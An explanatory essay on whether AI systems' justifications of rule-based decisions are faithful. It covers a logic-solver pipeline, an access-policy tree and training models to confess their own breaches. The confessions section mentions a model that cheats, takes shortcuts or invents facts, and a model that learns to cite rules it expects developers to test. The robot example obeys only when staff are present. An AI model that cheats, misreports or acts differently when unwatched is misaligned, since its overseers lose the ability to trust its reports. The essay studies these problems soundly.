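| Exact planner | Plan again without it | Plan again in an altered shop | Rules, weights and model of the shop | A label such as "bought" that is wrong |
| Approximate planner | Search again with the same limits | The same, in an altered shop | Saved search tree and error bounds | A better trip outside the search |
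| Rules with learned rewards | Set separate penalties to zero; otherwise retrain | Remove staff or alarms | Value of each component, shield overrides | A component that responds to something other than its name suggests |
| Neural policy with a fitted rule | No rule to delete | The main test | Inputs and actions only | A rival rule that nobody listed |
| Language model | Delete it from the instructions | The main test, with repeated runs | Instructions and trace | A rule learned in training, or the effect of wording |

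The owner of a language model has the weakest evidence, because the trace in the last row isn't a record of the computation. That is a reason to consider designs in which something other than the model makes the decision.

### Letting a logic engine decide

Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026), in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, use language models to translate and a logic program to decide. Their system works in five steps:

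1. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, translates the written policy into an answer set program, a set of logical rules that can include defaults and exceptions. This happens once for each policy. The model also writes a form listing the facts that the program needs.
2. When a query arrives, another language model fills in the form. It sees the form and the query but not the policy.
3. Ordinary code turns the completed form into logical statements.
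4. A solver called Clingo works out which conclusions follow from the rules and facts.
5. More ordinary code turns the conclusion into a decision, such as a fee in dollars.

A justification that names the rules the solver applied would be faithful to the solver's decision because those rules produced the result, as with the exact planner's answers. The owner can also delete a rule and rerun the solver without the random variation of a language model.

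Nair and colleagues measured accuracy, not the faithfulness of explanations. They compared the system with language models that received the whole policy and answered directly. These are the results for the largest and smallest of their four models, where "alone" means the better of two prompts, one with a worked example and one without (the workplace policy had only the latter):

| Task | GPT-OSS-120B alone | With the solver | Granite-4.1 8B alone | With the solver |
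|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline baggage fees | 38% | 100% | 1% | 61% |
| Income tax | 10% | 31% | 0% | 31% |
| Basketball transfer rules | 25% | 48% | 32% | 36% |
| Workplace conduct policy | 95% | 96% | 96% | 93% |

They also reworded each query in six ways, for example by adding distracting details or a frustrated tone. With the solver, accuracy fell by at most seven percentage points on any task. No model answered any of the reworded tax queries correctly without the solver.

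The comparison somewhat favors the solver. When the models answered tax questions directly, their replies averaged fewer than 30 tokens, which left almost no room for working. Models given room to calculate step by step might have done much better. Also, none of the four is a current frontier model.

The table also suggests where the remaining errors come from. All four models, ranging from 8 billion to 120 billion parameters, scored exactly 31% on tax. If misreading the queries were the main problem, the larger models should have done better, so the likelier cause is the translated tax program, which all four shared. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that the translation doesn't always cover a whole policy and that some of their programs have known gaps. In the airline task, the models also shared a program, but one got a perfect score and the smallest got 61%, so the smallest model must have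 filled in the form wrongly.

So with this design, errors arise in the translation instead of the reasoning. A solver that receives the false fact bought(watch) will let the robot leave and can correctly report that no rule forbade it. Missing facts are also dangerous, because the program can fall back on its defaults and still reach a conclusion. To check the justification, someone has to compare the program with the written policy and the completed form with the query. The program and the form are short enough for a person to read, which is an advantage over a network's hidden states.

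The advantage shrinks when a rule calls for judgement. The workplace policy forbids, for example, working under the influence of drugs, and the hard part is deciding whether a described situation counts. The language model makes that decision when it fills in the form. The solver then applies a simple rule to the answer, so citing that rule leaves out the judgement that people would dispute.

Even a complete translation may leave a choice open. In 94 of the 300 airline queries, the solver found more than one acceptable answer, for example because a passenger had several bags and the policy didn't specify which one travelled free. Nair and colleagues added an instruction to choose the cheapest answer. A faithful justification of the fee would have to mention that instruction as well as the airline's rules.

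### Reasons built into an access policy

Access-control systems can tie the reason to the decision without a language model. *EXTree* (Chowdary and Sural, 2026) arranges an access policy as a tree. Each branching point tests one attribute of the request, such as the person's role or department, and each branch stands for a possible value of that attribute. A request that follows matching branches to the end of the tree gets access. If no branch matches at some point, the system denies the request and starts its explanation from there.

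The program then searches the tree for changes that would lead to access. Each attribute has a score for how hard it is to change, so the search ranks finishing a training course ahead of getting a new role. The advice should be recourse-valid because the program suggests only changes that end at a branch granting access. On a healthcare data set, it found such changes for every denied request in a fraction of a millisecond, usually with one or two attributes to change.

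The point where the request stopped faithfully records how the system denied it, but that point depends on the order of the tests. If a request fails on both role and clearance, the tree stops at whichever attribute it tests first. Chowdary and Sural put attributes that are hard to change near the top because that makes the search faster. Someone told only where the request stopped could mistake the order of the tests for a ranking of reasons.

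One of their examples shows why such advice needs checking. The printed policy admits administrators, interns with medium clearance, and managers in human resources with low clearance. It therefore denies a human resources manager with medium clearance. For this manager, two of the search methods produce the advice to move to Finance, but none of the three rules admits a manager from Finance. Either the tree contains a rule that the printed policy leaves out, or the manager would still be denied after following the advice.

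Organisations may also want to keep parts of a policy secret. Chowdary and Sural hid a growing share of the conditions from the explanation program. The program found advice for 82% of denied requests when 70% of conditions were visible, for 53% when half were visible, and for none when 30% or less were visible. The advice also became harder to follow, because hidden conditions ruled out some of the easier changes. Such advice can be true and still suggest that no easier way exists, so the system should at least disclose that it has withheld some options.

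### Training models to report their own breaches

When a language model has to make the decision itself, developers can try to train it to report honestly. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) introduced an early version of this, in which the model writes a second text, the confession, after its normal answer. According to Quartz, the confession must list every explicit and implicit instruction, state whether the model followed each one, and flag any shortcuts or invented facts. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* identifies the trained model as GPT-5 Thinking.

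A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty and completeness, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the original answer, so a model that cheated on the task loses no reward by admitting it. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare this to an anonymous tip line where the model can report itself and still keep what it gained. In the same passage, which Willison (2026) quotes, they hypothesize that such training will make confessions as honest as possible. They also compare confessions with chain-of-thought monitoring, but call those comparisons preliminary.

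The separate reward removes an obvious motive for concealment, but a model can confess only what it recognises as a breach. A model that believes it bought the watch because the till beeped would honestly report that it had followed every rule. The reward model may also be unable to tell an honest confession from one that merely looks honest.

Confessions also cover only whether the model complied with its instructions, and don't identify which rule made it comply. A robot that leaves the watch alone only because staff are present has broken no rule, so it has nothing to confess until it finds the shop empty and takes the watch.

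Developers could train models to cite the rules that produced their decisions by scoring them with the tests above. After a model cited a rule, developers would delete that rule from its instructions or change the facts the rule depends on, and reward the model only if its action changed as the citation implied. The experiment that trained GPT-4o to report its own preference weights offers some encouragement, because training on accurate reports improved later ones. But the score would depend on the quality of the test cases, and a model could learn to cite whichever rule developers usually change.
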